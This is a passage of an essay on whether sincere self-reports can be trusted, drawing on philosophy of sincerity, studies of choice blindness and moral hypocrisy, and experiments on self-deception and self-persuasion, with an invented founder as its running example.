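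The philosophers D. H. Mellor and Michael Ridge avoid this by asking what state of mind the speaker believes she is in. Mellor says that a sincere assertion expresses "what one believes one believes". Ridge adds that the speaker may also be wrong about what her words express. If Elvis thinks that "sorry" expresses shame, and says it to Priscilla because he feels ashamed but not regretful, Ridge counts him as sincere. On this approach, the founder is sincere in both her interview and her toast.

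A rival of hers might have the opposite illusion. The rival thinks of herself as a hard-headed businesswoman who talks about the climate to win grants. In fact she cares about it deeply, and has several times turned down better-paid work for its sake without asking herself why. When she says "I do this for the climate", she thinks she is lying. Mellor and Ridge would call her insincere, although what she says is true.

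Andreas Stokke reaches the same verdicts. He holds that an utterance is insincere if and only if it communicates something that doesn't correspond to the speaker's conscious attitudes. The founder's words match her conscious attitudes, so she is sincere, whatever her unconscious motives. This view is attractive because people can answer for what they consciously think, and it seems harsh to accuse someone of insincerity over a motive she has never noticed. But if Stokke is right, an investor who learns that the founder is sincere still doesn't know whether she is right about her own motives.

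### Beliefs that a speaker would disown

Unnsteinsson (2023), in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, argues against Stokke that unconscious states can determine whether someone is sincere. He defines an implicit belief as one that is ready to influence what a person does although she isn't disposed to ascribe it to herself. As an example of how people can manage impressions without knowing it, he cites a finding that professionals speak at a lower pitch when giving expert advice than when asked for directions.

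Unnsteinsson's main case concerns a birthday present. "A golden bathtub would be nice" can be a firm recommendation or just one idea among several. The speaker firmly believes that his friend should have a golden bathtub, but he would be ashamed to admit to such a vulgar opinion, so he tells himself that he is only making a suggestion. He is trying to be sincere. Unnsteinsson concludes that the speaker expresses the attitude he really has, which is the firm one, so the speaker's assistant has misunderstood him if she buys a gold chaise longue instead.

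The founder might do something similar by telling her staff that "the awards dinner could be useful". She thinks she is mentioning an option, but she is set on going. Her claim to work only for the climate is different, because nobody can use that sentence to express a wish for status. Unnsteinsson says that his argument about meaning doesn't extend to speakers who believe the opposite of what they assert.

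Another of Unnsteinsson's cases is closer to the founder's. Gunnvör, an Icelander, treats rocks where elves supposedly live with great care, but scoffs if anyone suggests that she believes in elves. She wants to dance at a club called The Tipsy Elf, which admits only believers, so she tells the gatekeeper that she believes in elves, thinking that this is a lie. Unnsteinsson calls her unintentionally sincere because her words match her implicit belief. The founder's case is the reverse, so by the same reasoning she would be unintentionally insincere.

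This reasoning works only if the founder has an implicit belief that contradicts what she says. She may have noticed at some level that she chases status, and avoid thinking about it. Or the wish for status may influence her without her ever having formed a belief about it, in which case she is simply mistaken. An interviewer could not tell the two cases apart, and quite possibly neither could she.

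### Grounds for talking about oneself

Eriksson doesn't think there is one correct account of sincerity. He suggests that philosophers can keep Searle's account for theories of speech, but that people who praise a speaker as sincere usually have something more demanding in mind. He calls it sincerity as a communicative virtue and gives it four conditions:

- The speaker believes she is in the state of mind that she believes her words express.
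- She wants her listener to believe this because of what she says.
- She doesn't want her listener to believe she is in any state of mind that she thinks she isn't in.
- She is properly justified in expressing that state of mind.

The third condition excludes St Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors approached and asked where Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and they rowed on. He believed what he said, but he knew they would infer that he was somebody else.

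The founder meets the first three conditions and has trouble with the fourth. Eriksson supports the fourth condition with the example of David, a sex addict who has repeatedly promised his wife to stop being unfaithful and broken his word every time. When he promises again, he thinks he intends to keep it. It seems wrong to praise his sincerity, since he should have known from his record that he won't. If he has just completed treatment that gives him reason to think he has changed, the same promise looks much better. Similarly, the founder may have had no reason to doubt that she worked only for the climate when she first said so. After twice choosing glamour over cutting carbon, she should at least have wondered whether it was true.

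Some evidence suggests that ordinary people expect speakers to have good reasons for what they say. *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (2021) reports that participants in all three countries considered it nearly as appropriate to assert a false belief as a true one if the speaker had good reasons to believe it. They did not think belief alone was enough. But they were judging whether a speaker should say something, and someone can think that David shouldn't have promised without thinking that he was insincere.

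*Epistemically exploitative bullshit* (Szanto 2022) summarises Bernard Williams's account of truthfulness, which treats accuracy and sincerity as two virtues. Accuracy is care in acquiring true beliefs, and sincerity is a disposition to say only what one believes. On this account, we can say that the founder is sincere but has not been accurate about herself. This seems clearer than Eriksson's fourth condition because it identifies what she did wrong. The objection is that "she was sincere" sounds like an acquittal, so listeners are unlikely to go on to ask whether she was accurate.

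| Account | Founder: thinks she works only for the climate, but status drives her | Rival: thinks she is faking concern for the climate, but has it |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Sincere if she is asserting a belief, insincere if she is voicing devotion | Insincere if she is asserting a belief, sincere if she is voicing devotion |
| Mellor, Ridge | Sincere | Insincere |
| Stokke | Sincere | Insincere |
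| Unnsteinsson, extended to these cases | Insincere, if she implicitly believes that status drives her | Sincere by accident, if she implicitly believes that she cares |
| Eriksson's communicative virtue | Not sincere, because her record gives her reason to doubt it | Insincere |

Perhaps none of these definitions is quite right. In *The Trouble with Being Sincere*, Chan and Kahane (2011) accept that there are persuasive counterexamples to the simple account, on which an assertion is insincere if and only if the speaker doesn't believe it. They consider four replacements, on which a speaker is insincere if, respectively, he doesn't express his belief in what he says, doesn't believe that he believes it, doesn't assent to it, or expresses none of these states. They argue that all four face counterexamples too.

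The founder would pass the simple test and probably all four replacements, since she assents to her claim, believes that she believes it, and says it because she believes it. She could fail the simple test only if beliefs consist more in what a person does than in what she tells herself. So part of the dispute about sincerity is a dispute about what a belief is.

In *Problems of sincerity*, Moran (2005) describes a common assumption that sincerity is valuable because it gives listeners fallible access to a speaker's beliefs, so they would do as well or better if they could see those beliefs directly. The founder's investors would gain little from seeing her conscious beliefs, which match what she told them. They would still be wrong about what she will do when status and the climate conflict.

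### Reasons people give for small choices

The founder's case is invented, but in 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people are often wrong about their own reasons. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had affected their choice, nearly all said no.

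A critic can reply that position may not have been anyone's reason for choosing. Someone who looks at the stockings from left to right and prefers the latest pair unless it seems worse will end up with a pair on the right without favouring that side. She would be correct to deny that she chose the pair for its position. But if she said she chose it because it was better made, she would still be wrong about what decided her choice.

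Nisbett and Wilson's explanation was that people don't observe the causes of their behaviour. They infer those causes from general ideas about why people do such things, much as an onlooker would, and they are right when the general idea happens to fit. The founder already has such an idea, because her company says on its website that it exists for the climate.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues ran a more dramatic experiment. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Then they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of each person's fifteen trials, they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. People reported only 13 per cent of the swaps, and in most of the remaining cases they explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Johansson and Hall called this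 choice blindness. They and their colleagues later found it with tastes and smells, and in answers to moral and political questions. Other researchers have found it with sounds and textures.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people noticed the swap and kept quiet. They asked 41 people to choose between colour photographs on a computer and swapped eight of the choices, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps. Afterwards the researchers told them what had happened and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. They identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not mentioned. Only 10 of the 41 mentioned the first swap, but 31 later picked it out. Their pupils had widened after the swaps whether or not they mentioned them.

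Ten participants never mentioned a swap. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for choosing them. These people knew, or strongly suspected, that the picture was not the one they had chosen, and defended it anyway because that seemed to be the task. An experimenter who had heard only their explanations would have mistaken their insincere answers for sincere errors.

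Their second experiment, with 23 participants, gave less clear results. It used black-and-white photographs of faces, like the original study. Participants reported about 60 per cent of the swaps, but later identified only 20 of the 68 they had not reported. Some of those 20 were probably lucky guesses, because participants also picked out pairs that nobody had swapped. Across the two experiments, participants later identified about two-thirds of the swaps they had not reported. They may really have missed the other third, which were mostly faces. Grassi and colleagues also warn that their results may not fully apply to experiments with conjuring tricks, where reporting a swap means accusing the experimenter in person.

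Even a swap that somebody misses may have little lasting effect. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate how likeable 20 faces were on a ten-point scale, then showed them three ratings that differed from their own by three points. People failed to notice nearly 41 per cent of the time. When they were later told about the changes and asked for their original ratings, they gave the altered rating only 3 per cent of the time. Some other studies have found that people come to like the substituted option more. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports such increases, but seconds after the choice, so it may not show whether they last.

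### Seeming fair to oneself

The experiments closest to the founder's case concern moral motives. In studies beginning in 1997, the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues asked students to divide two tasks between themselves and another participant, who did not exist. One task offered raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered nothing. The researchers provided a coin and told the students that most people thought a coin toss was the fairest method. Across the studies, about half the students tossed it. Of those who did, between 85 and 90 per cent gave themselves the better task, whereas a fair coin would have given it to about 50 per cent. These students also rated the way they had decided as more moral than students who took the better task without tossing the coin rated theirs.

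Batson called this moral hypocrisy, a wish to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. In one study, some students faced a mirror, which makes people more aware of themselves. Among these students, half of those who tossed the coin got the better task, as chance would predict. So the cheating seems to have depended on students not looking too closely at what they were doing.

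Batson inferred the cheating from totals, because some students really had won the toss and nobody could tell which. A recent version of the task removes that uncertainty. In *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025), 211 students could assign the tasks directly or ask a computer to draw one at random. The researchers programmed the draw to always give the student mathematics problems instead of the picture-matching game, so any student who reported drawing the game contradicted what was on the screen.

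This kind of experiment can show who cheated, but not what the cheats believed about themselves. A student might have knowingly lied about the draw, or persuaded himself that the first draw was only a trial. Researchers have yet to settle this. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025), participants who blamed people more hypocritically were less willing to make an effort for others. The paper recommends testing directly whether hypocrites' moral intentions are deceptive or genuine. If they are mostly deceptive, Batson's students resemble the liar among the six founders, and we would need other evidence that someone like the founder who believes she works only for the climate can be wrong about her motives.

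### From photographs to a career

Some of these studies apply better than others to someone's life's work. Choice blindness is mainly about whether people remember what they chose, but the founder remembers choosing sports cars and is mistaken about why. The stockings and coin studies are better comparisons because the people in them knew what they had done but gave a poor account of the reason.

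The choices were also trivial, and people may know their reasons better when they care about the choice. Grassi and colleagues point to experiments in which people noticed almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, and to others in which people with strong opinions noticed more changes than people with weak ones. But *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) reports no such advantage among 87 adolescents. They immediately detected 11.1 per cent of changes when the subject was highly relevant to them and 9.5 per cent when it wasn't. Caring may improve people's memory of their answers without improving their knowledge of their motives.

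A long career could make self-knowledge easier or harder. The founder has made hundreds of decisions, so she has far more evidence about herself than a shopper who has looked at four pairs of stockings. But she also has more at stake, and has had years to rehearse her explanations. A laboratory study lasting a few minutes can't show which effect is stronger.

The studies also cannot measure how much each of several motives contributes. The founder might care a good deal about the climate and still choose status whenever the two conflict. She would then be right that she cares about the climate but wrong that it is her only motive. This is probably a common mistake, since most people who have worked at something for years have more than one reason for it, and a single admirable reason sounds better in an interview.

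Her critics have no special insight into her motives either. If Nisbett and Wilson are right that people explain themselves with general ideas about human behaviour, a critic who says "founders always want fame" is doing the same thing from the outside. Useful evidence comes from choices where different motives would lead to different actions, such as the choice between ferries and cars. One such choice could have many explanations, but a long run of choices that all favoured the same motive would be good evidence that she had it, even if she sincerely denied it.

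### Sincerity itself is bullshit

Frankfurt ends *On Bullshit* by claiming that "sincerity itself is bullshit". He has in mind people who no longer believe that anyone can find out how things really are. They give up on describing the world correctly and try instead to be true to themselves by describing their own minds honestly.

Frankfurt gives several reasons why this retreat to sincerity fails. He argues that it is "preposterous" to suppose that we have a definite nature that can be described correctly or incorrectly if nothing else does. We exist as conscious beings only in response to other things, so we cannot know ourselves without knowing them. Nothing in theory or experience suggests that the truth about oneself is the easiest truth to know. Our natures are also less stable than those of other things, and "insofar as this is the case," he concludes, sincerity is bullshit.

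The experiments support the claim that self-knowledge isn't especially easy, at least for the reasons behind a choice. They support the claim about instability less well, because people in the study of likeable faces hardly ever adopted the altered ratings, and most participants in the photograph experiment knew which pictures they had chosen. Facts about oneself, like other facts, seem to vary a great deal in how easy they are to know.

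Even if every premise is true, the argument needs another step to show that the speaker is bullshitting. For Frankfurt, the essence of bullshit is indifference to how things are. A founder who wants to know her motives, goes over her past decisions and still gets the answer wrong is no more a bullshitter than a chemist who misreads a result. The conclusion does follow for a founder who has stopped asking whether her description of herself is correct and offers the strength of her feeling instead. An interviewer could test this by asking about the ferries. If the question worries her, she cares about getting herself right. If she just repeats with more feeling that she works only for the climate, Frankfurt's charge begins to fit.

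Mason's review *How is it that “sincerity itself is bullshit”?* compares this ending with the philosopher Charles Taylor's complaint about people who think "My view is worthwhile because it is mine". Taylor still thinks authenticity is worth seeking, as long as people measure themselves against standards they did not invent. Mason reads Frankfurt as rejecting any attempt to be true to one's own nature as if it were definite and knowable. That goes a little further than Frankfurt's text, which mocks people who think the self is definite but nothing else is. That part of his argument doesn't apply to someone who thinks both batteries and motives can be investigated.

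In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre attacked the ideal of sincerity, which holds that people should be what they are. Sartre replies that a person is never anything in the way that an inkwell is an inkwell, because she is always free to act differently. His café waiter moves a little too precisely, as though playing at being a waiter, because being a waiter is a part he has to keep performing. A man who sincerely confesses that he is wicked treats his wickedness as a fixed property, like his height. He also gets some credit for facing it, and can put off the question of what he will do tomorrow. Sartre calls this kind of evasion bad faith, meaning lying to oneself, and argues that the pursuit of sincerity has the same structure.

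Sartre and Frankfurt both deny that a sincere person has a settled self to report. Frankfurt thinks that our natures are unstable and hard to know, while Sartre thinks that we are free and use descriptions of ourselves to avoid noticing it. Sartre also refuses to explain bad faith by an unconscious mind, so on his view the founder must in some way be aware of what she is hiding from herself. Stokke's account doesn't allow for this half-awareness, which sounds paradoxical, but it describes the person who changes the subject whenever ferries come up.

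Szanto connects Sartre and Frankfurt through Sartre's 1946 essay on antisemites. Sartre writes that the antisemite's conviction is strong "because he has chosen first of all to be impervious" to reason and experience. Frankfurt's bullshitter hides from other people that he doesn't care about the truth, and on Szanto's reading a person in bad faith also deceives himself. If Sartre is right, the founder's total lack of doubt does not count in her favour, because she may have had to work to avoid doubting.

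Sartre's argument is weaker against plain reports than against claims about what sort of person one is. Even if the founder could choose ferries next year, status may still have decided her last two choices. But the argument does apply to "I am someone who works only for the climate", and to a confession like "I suppose I'm just a status-seeker", which might win her a reputation for candour and excuse her next choice in advance. She could instead tell the interviewer that she has twice chosen sports cars over ferries that would have saved more carbon. She doesn't need to understand her motives to say this, and anyone can check it.

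## What does a speaker's earnestness prove?

When a founder plainly believes that her battery will last ten years, many investors count her conviction as a reason to believe it too. This is often sensible. An engineer who has worked on a battery for five years has probably seen far more of the evidence than her audience has, so her credible earnestness (visible and real conviction that leads hearers to trust her) gives them a rough indication of test results they haven't seen. How reliable that indication is depends on what she would have believed if the tests had gone badly.

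### From "she believes it" to "it is true"

Suppose an investor thinks, before the pitch, that a battery of this kind has a 20 per cent chance of lasting ten years. He then learns for certain that the speaker believes it will. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the size of the change. It is simplest in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so 20 per cent is odds of 0.25:

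odds after = odds before × P(she believes it if it lasts) / P(she believes it if it fails)

Suppose that 20 of 100 new batteries will last and 80 will fail. An ordinary engineer with no stake in the company might believe in 90 per cent of the good batteries and, because tests sometimes mislead her, in 30 per cent of the bad ones. She would then believe in 18 good batteries and 24 bad ones, so her belief in a battery raises the chance that it is good from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent. A founder who needs the company to survive might believe in 95 per cent of the good batteries and 90 per cent of the bad ones, or 19 good and 72 bad. Her belief raises the chance only to about 21 per cent, because she is almost as likely to believe in a bad battery as in a good one.

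| | Ordinary engineer | Founder who would believe either way |
|---|---|---|
| It lasts, and she believes in it | 18 | 19 |
| It lasts, and she doubts it | 2 | 1 |
| It fails, and she believes in it | 24 | 72 |
| It fails, and she doubts it | 56 | 8 |
| Chance that it lasts if she believes in it | 18 in 42, or 43% | 19 in 91, or 21% |
| Chance that it lasts if she doubts it | 2 in 58, or 3% | 1 in 9, or 11% |

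The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The engineer and the founder may be equally sincere and look equally convinced, but they differ in what they would have believed about a bad battery, which nobody can see in their faces. The founder's doubts are also much stronger evidence than her confidence. A doubt nearly halves the chance that her battery will last, while her confidence raises it by about one percentage point.

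The engineer's belief is useful only as a substitute for evidence. If the investor has already read all the test results and can interpret them as well as she can, her belief should hardly change his.

### Only believers start companies

People who doubt that a battery will last ten years seldom leave their jobs to build it, so most founders whom investors meet believe in their products. If every founder does, the probability that a founder believes is 1 whether her battery lasts or fails, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If an investor knows that one in five founders' batteries last, finding out that this founder is earnest tells him nothing more about whether hers will. Her belief may have been good evidence when she was still deciding whether to start the company, but the success rate among founders already reflects it, so he shouldn't count it twice.

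Selection can make a speaker's belief nearly worthless as evidence, even when each person judges well. Suppose ten engineers independently assess the same design, each with the ordinary engineer's 70 per cent chance of recognising a bad one. If the design is bad, the chance that all ten recognise this is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 per cent. The other 97 per cent of the time, at least one engineer believes in it and goes on to raise money. A good design would almost certainly find a believer too. The investor will therefore almost always hear an earnest pitch either way, so learning that somebody believes in the design should raise his estimate that it is good only from 20 per cent to about 20.5. He would learn far more by asking how many engineers turned it down.

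### Judging belief from a speaker's manner

So far the investor has known that the speaker believes her claim. Real investors have to judge belief from a speaker's words and manner, and people are bad at it. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 people, without special training or equipment, judged whether others were lying. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. They accepted 61 per cent of true statements as true, but also 53 per cent of lies.

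With judges like these, seeming honest is very weak evidence of belief. Suppose the ordinary engineer would make her claim whether or not she believed it, and that her manner depends only on her belief. If her battery lasts, the probability that she will seem honest is 0.9 × 0.61 + 0.1 × 0.53, or about 0.60. If it fails, the probability is 0.3 × 0.61 + 0.7 × 0.53, or about 0.55. An investor who finds her honest should therefore raise his estimate of the chance that the battery will last from 20 per cent to about 21 per cent. If he knew that she believed her claim, he should raise it to about 43 per cent.

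The judges in such experiments usually watch strangers for a short time. An investor who questions a founder for months and calls her former colleagues should do better, though mostly because he can check what she says.

### How can anyone deceive herself?

When the battery is bad, the founder in the table still believes in it nine times out of ten. She isn't lying, and she has seen the poor results, so something must lead her from those results to the wrong belief. This is usually called self-deception, but philosophers have found it hard to explain how it is possible.

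Taking the word "self-deception" literally creates two puzzles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* explains that the traditional approach models self-deception on deliberately deceiving someone else. If the founder deceives herself this way, she must believe as deceiver that the battery will fail and, at the same time, believe as victim that it will last. Philosophers call this the static puzzle. The dynamic puzzle is that a deceiver has to hide her plan from her victim, so the founder would have to carry out a plan while hiding it from herself.

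Donald Davidson's solution was to divide the mind into compartments, so that a person can hold contradictory beliefs without ever comparing them. David Pears went further and proposed separate subagents within one person, each rational in its own right. Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, objects that on such views one part of the self deceives another, and nobody deceives herself. It is also unclear how independent these parts are supposed to be. Other philosophers have spread the deception over time. Someone who deliberately writes the wrong time for a dull meeting in his diary, and later misses it, has deceived his future self without any paradox. But this doesn't explain the founder's case, because she deceives herself about results in front of her now.

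Alfred Mele's account of self-deception doesn't require an intention to deceive. In his best-known example, which Krstić quotes, Sid is fond of his classmate Roz and wants her to love him. Roz refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a steady boyfriend. Because he wants her love, Sid decides that she is playing hard to get so that he will prove his own, and he treats her refusals as evidence that she loves him. He never planned to fool himself, and he need not believe at any point that Roz doesn't love him.

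Porcher (2012), in *Against the Deflationary Account of Self-Deception*, lists the four conditions that Mele considers sufficient for someone to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief:

- The belief is false.
- She treats relevant evidence in a way that her motives bias.
- This biased treatment causes the belief in the normal way.
- The evidence she has supports the opposite belief better.

The founder meets all four. When a cell dies after four years' worth of charging, she suspects the test equipment and has it checked, but she checks nothing when a cell does well. Each step may look reasonable, since test equipment does fail, but over a hundred cells this habit removes most of the bad results and none of the good ones. Mele also describes people who focus mainly on evidence they welcome, and people who search hard for such evidence while overlooking contrary evidence that would be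 easier to find.

Mele's account avoids both puzzles, but critics think it understates the inner conflict in self-deception. Porcher discusses Amélie Rorty's example of Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist who ignores symptoms in herself that any medical student would recognise and steers friends away from the subject. Yet she has begun to draw up a detailed will and writes unusually affectionate letters to distant relatives, urging them to visit soon, so she seems to know that she has cancer. Mele replies that she believes she doesn't have cancer but also believes there is a significant chance that she does. Paul Noordhof doubts that the comforting belief could last long alongside the worrying one.

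Porcher adds that a wish alone cannot explain why someone avoids evidence. An author who wants a journal to accept his paper has no reason to avoid its letters unless something in his mind registers that they may contain a rejection. Porcher concludes that self-deceivers are in a muddled state that neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't" describes accurately. If that is right, people who say that the founder really believes her ten-year claim are claiming too much. Her conduct may show more than her speech. A founder who speaks with certainty about her battery in interviews but keeps postponing the lifetime test is behaving much like Dr Androvna.

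Krstić objects that Sid has simply made a mistake, which doesn't count as deceiving. He proposes instead that self-deception requires behaviour whose function is to mislead. On all of these accounts, the founder's wishes help determine what she sincerely says. That matters more to an investor than the dispute does, because it makes her sincerity poor evidence about the battery.

### Believing it in order to sell it

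Mele's founder believes in her battery because she wants it to work. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested another reason for self-deception in 1976, in a foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If animals often deceive one another, natural selection should favour those that spot deception. It should then also favour deceivers who hide some of their motives from themselves, so that they don't give themselves away.

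Trivers later developed the idea into a full theory with the psychologist William von Hippel. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) names three advantages of deceiving oneself before deceiving others. A self-deceived founder gives off none of the signs of conscious lying. She avoids the mental effort of keeping a false story straight while remembering the true one. And if investors find out, they are likely to punish her less, because she really believed what she told them. On this theory, self-deception benefits speakers partly because people defend those who are sincere.

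In one of the commentaries published alongside the article, *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, Pinker (2011) admires the theory but thinks that psychologists overuse it. He wants to keep the word "self-deception" for cases where a person has two representations of some fact, one accurate and one false, and the part of her with the accurate one controls what the other part learns. Someone who is merely too optimistic has only one representation, an inaccurate one, so she is no more self-deceived than a badly adjusted thermostat.

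Pinker also argues that self-deception is useful only if there is an audience to deceive. He thinks it is unnecessary for motivation, though psychologists often suggest that people overrate their chances in order to motivate themselves. He imagines a venture that is a good bet with a 35 per cent chance of success. A mind that acts only above 50 per cent would need to fool itself into believing the chance was 70. It would be simpler to act on anything above 30 per cent and keep an accurate estimate, because a false one would distort every other decision that depends on it.

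The argument doesn't apply when investors are watching. The founder can lower her own threshold for taking risks, but not theirs. If they won't fund a 35 per cent chance and can tell when she is only pretending to believe it is 70, she gains by actually believing it. This belief also has the drawback Pinker describes, because she will use the same figure when she decides how long a guarantee to offer her customers.

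In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that the theory overlooks the moral discomfort people feel when they deceive, and whether listeners find self-deceptive speech credible. They prefer to explain such speech as self-signalling, in which people make declarations partly to themselves, as evidence of the sort of person they are. This could explain why some of these declarations sound like rituals, and why what self-deceivers say often differs from what they think. Listeners who hear the strain in such declarations may trust them less.

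The lie-detection figures raise another problem for Trivers. If listeners accept 53 per cent of lies and only 61 per cent of true statements, believing one's own story seems to earn very little extra trust, and false beliefs can do harm. His argument works only if listeners are better at spotting lies outside the laboratory than in it. That may well have been true for most of human history, when people mainly lied to relatives and neighbours who knew them well, but laboratory studies of strangers can't confirm it.

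*Reflections on self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) collects ten questions from commentators, the first of which is whether self-deception requires two representations. A later test by von Hippel and Trivers did not rely on two representations.

### Do persuaders convince themselves first?

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, asked people to write a persuasive speech about a fictional man named Mark. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes the design. The 306 online participants had a bonus that depended on how persuasive they were. Some had to present Mark as likeable, some as unlikeable, and the rest had to convey whatever impression they formed. They learned about him from short videos, which they could stop watching at any break. Some participants first saw Mark return a wallet and recycle, and later saw him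 punch a friend and catcall. Others saw the bad behavior first.

People asked to make Mark likeable stopped watching sooner if the pleasant videos came first. They ended up with a better opinion of him, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. Likewise, people asked to make him unlikeable stopped sooner if the unpleasant videos came first, ended up with a worse opinion of him, and wrote speeches that others found more convincing. These writers misinformed their readers, but on Pinker's definition they did not deceive themselves, because someone who stops watching before the punch has no accurate picture of Mark to suppress.

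However, the researchers assigned the writers' goals but not their beliefs, so the writers who convinced themselves may have been more persuasive for some other reason, such as having more pleasant anecdotes fresh in their minds.

In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) gave 288 people an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers", face to face, that they had done well. The rest did not know about the interviews. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of having come in the top two of their group, under a payment rule that made an honest estimate the most profitable. Accurate estimates would have averaged 50 per cent. Those who knew about the interviews gave an average estimate of 62.0 per cent, and the others 57.8.

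That difference is small, and it stops being statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level if one leaves out a single person in the comparison group who gave an estimate of 5 per cent. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8 against 54.4 per cent, so the effect is probably real.

The economists then changed the contestants' beliefs at random by showing each of them a ball drawn by a computer. If the contestant was in the top two, 15 of the 20 balls were black, and otherwise only 5 were. A black ball was therefore three times as likely for someone in the top two, which made it exactly as informative as the ordinary engineer's belief. Some contestants drew the misleading colour by chance and became sincerely too confident or too modest. Each contestant then said one sentence to each of four employers, giving a percentage chance of being in the top two.

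For every percentage point the ball added to a contestant's private belief, the employers' estimates rose by about a third of a point. Part of the effect came through the number contestants stated, and about as much came through something else, presumably their voice or expression. The employers could hardly tell who had done well. Among contestants who drew the same colour, those who were actually in the top two got estimates only about four points higher, which could easily be chance. So the employers' estimates reflected the contestants' mistaken beliefs as well as their accurate ones.

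In some sessions, employers first took a three-minute tutorial on spotting liars, with tips such as watching for fidgeting and fast breathing. Very few contestants in those sessions drew a misleading ball, so the results can't show whether the training helped.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also report that people overestimate their performance more when they expect to persuade others. When people could gather information about how well they did, they looked for it in ways likely to bring good news, and the extra confidence made them more persuasive. The increase in confidence was small. People with a persuasive task estimated their scores about 0.65 points higher on a scale from 0 to 31.

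Overconfidence may also help people outside experiments. In a two-year study of almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys, described in Scientific American, boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, though they did not become better athletes or enjoy better mental health. Overrating their intelligence did not make them more popular, perhaps because teenage boys admire sport more. The psychologist Hugo Mercier, who did not take part in the research, suspects that overconfidence may backfire in the long run, when other people have had time to compare the promises with the results. Experiments that use a one-sentence interview or a speech about Mark cannot test that.

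### Debaters who drew a side at random

A founder may believe in her company because she pitches it, or she may have chosen it because she already believed in it. Debating tournaments separate these two explanations, because chance decides which side each speaker takes. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. After learning the motion and their side, debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, they estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, for example, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel. If true, this would help the side arguing for the motion.

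At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, future opponents held the same views on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs about the facts were about seven percentage points apart, with each side leaning towards what suited it. They also differed by about six points on how likely the side in favour of the motion was to win the same debate in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. Because a random draw caused these gaps, they cannot be evidence about the motion.

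The gaps were hard to remove. After an hour of listening to the other side, the debaters were still about five points apart on the facts and about eight points apart on who would win. Paying up to €50 instead of €5 for an accurate answer made no clear difference. More experienced debaters had about half as large a gap on the facts, but they were just as partial about which side would win. Even knowing about the effect doesn't seem to prevent it, because the tournaments' judges, most of them experienced debaters, predicted it fairly well.

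Debaters persuaded themselves partly because they thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other and didn't allow for having looked harder on that side. This accounted for 44 per cent of the gap in confidence about who would win, but only 14 per cent of the gap on the facts. It fits Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that human reasoning developed for winning arguments, so that people who collect points for one side convince themselves as a by-product. If so, self-persuasion needs no special adaptation for deceiving others. Schwardmann and colleagues' experiment doesn't distinguish between this theory and Trivers's. Debaters who happened to agree with their side beforehand got slightly higher marks, but this is only weak evidence that belief helps a speaker.

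The effects were also much smaller than in seven earlier laboratory experiments. Relative to the spread of people's answers, they were on average about 21 per cent as large. In one of those experiments, 94 people in a mock legal dispute formed different views of a fair settlement depending on which side they were to argue. When other researchers repeated that experiment exactly, the effects were about half the original size. Laboratory studies probably overstate how far people persuade themselves, partly because journals prefer striking results and partly because researchers choose topics with plenty of room for bias.

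Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalysed the debating data and found that the main results hold. Allowing for the debaters' earlier answers reduced the gap in factual beliefs only from 7.2 to 6.2 points. But almost all of the movement was among people arguing for a motion, whose beliefs shifted by 9.3 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.5 for those arguing against. Schwardmann and colleagues had compared the debaters with the judges instead, and concluded that both sides moved equally. If the reanalysis is right, people, including founders, may be more prone to convince themselves when they propose something than when they oppose it. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with new debaters.

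A gap of seven points would not by itself turn the ordinary engineer into the founder who believes either way. But it appeared within fifteen minutes, among people with nothing at stake except winning a debate. A founder may argue the same side every day for years with her livelihood at risk, and we can't tell from the experiments how much that would shift her beliefs.

### What conviction can show

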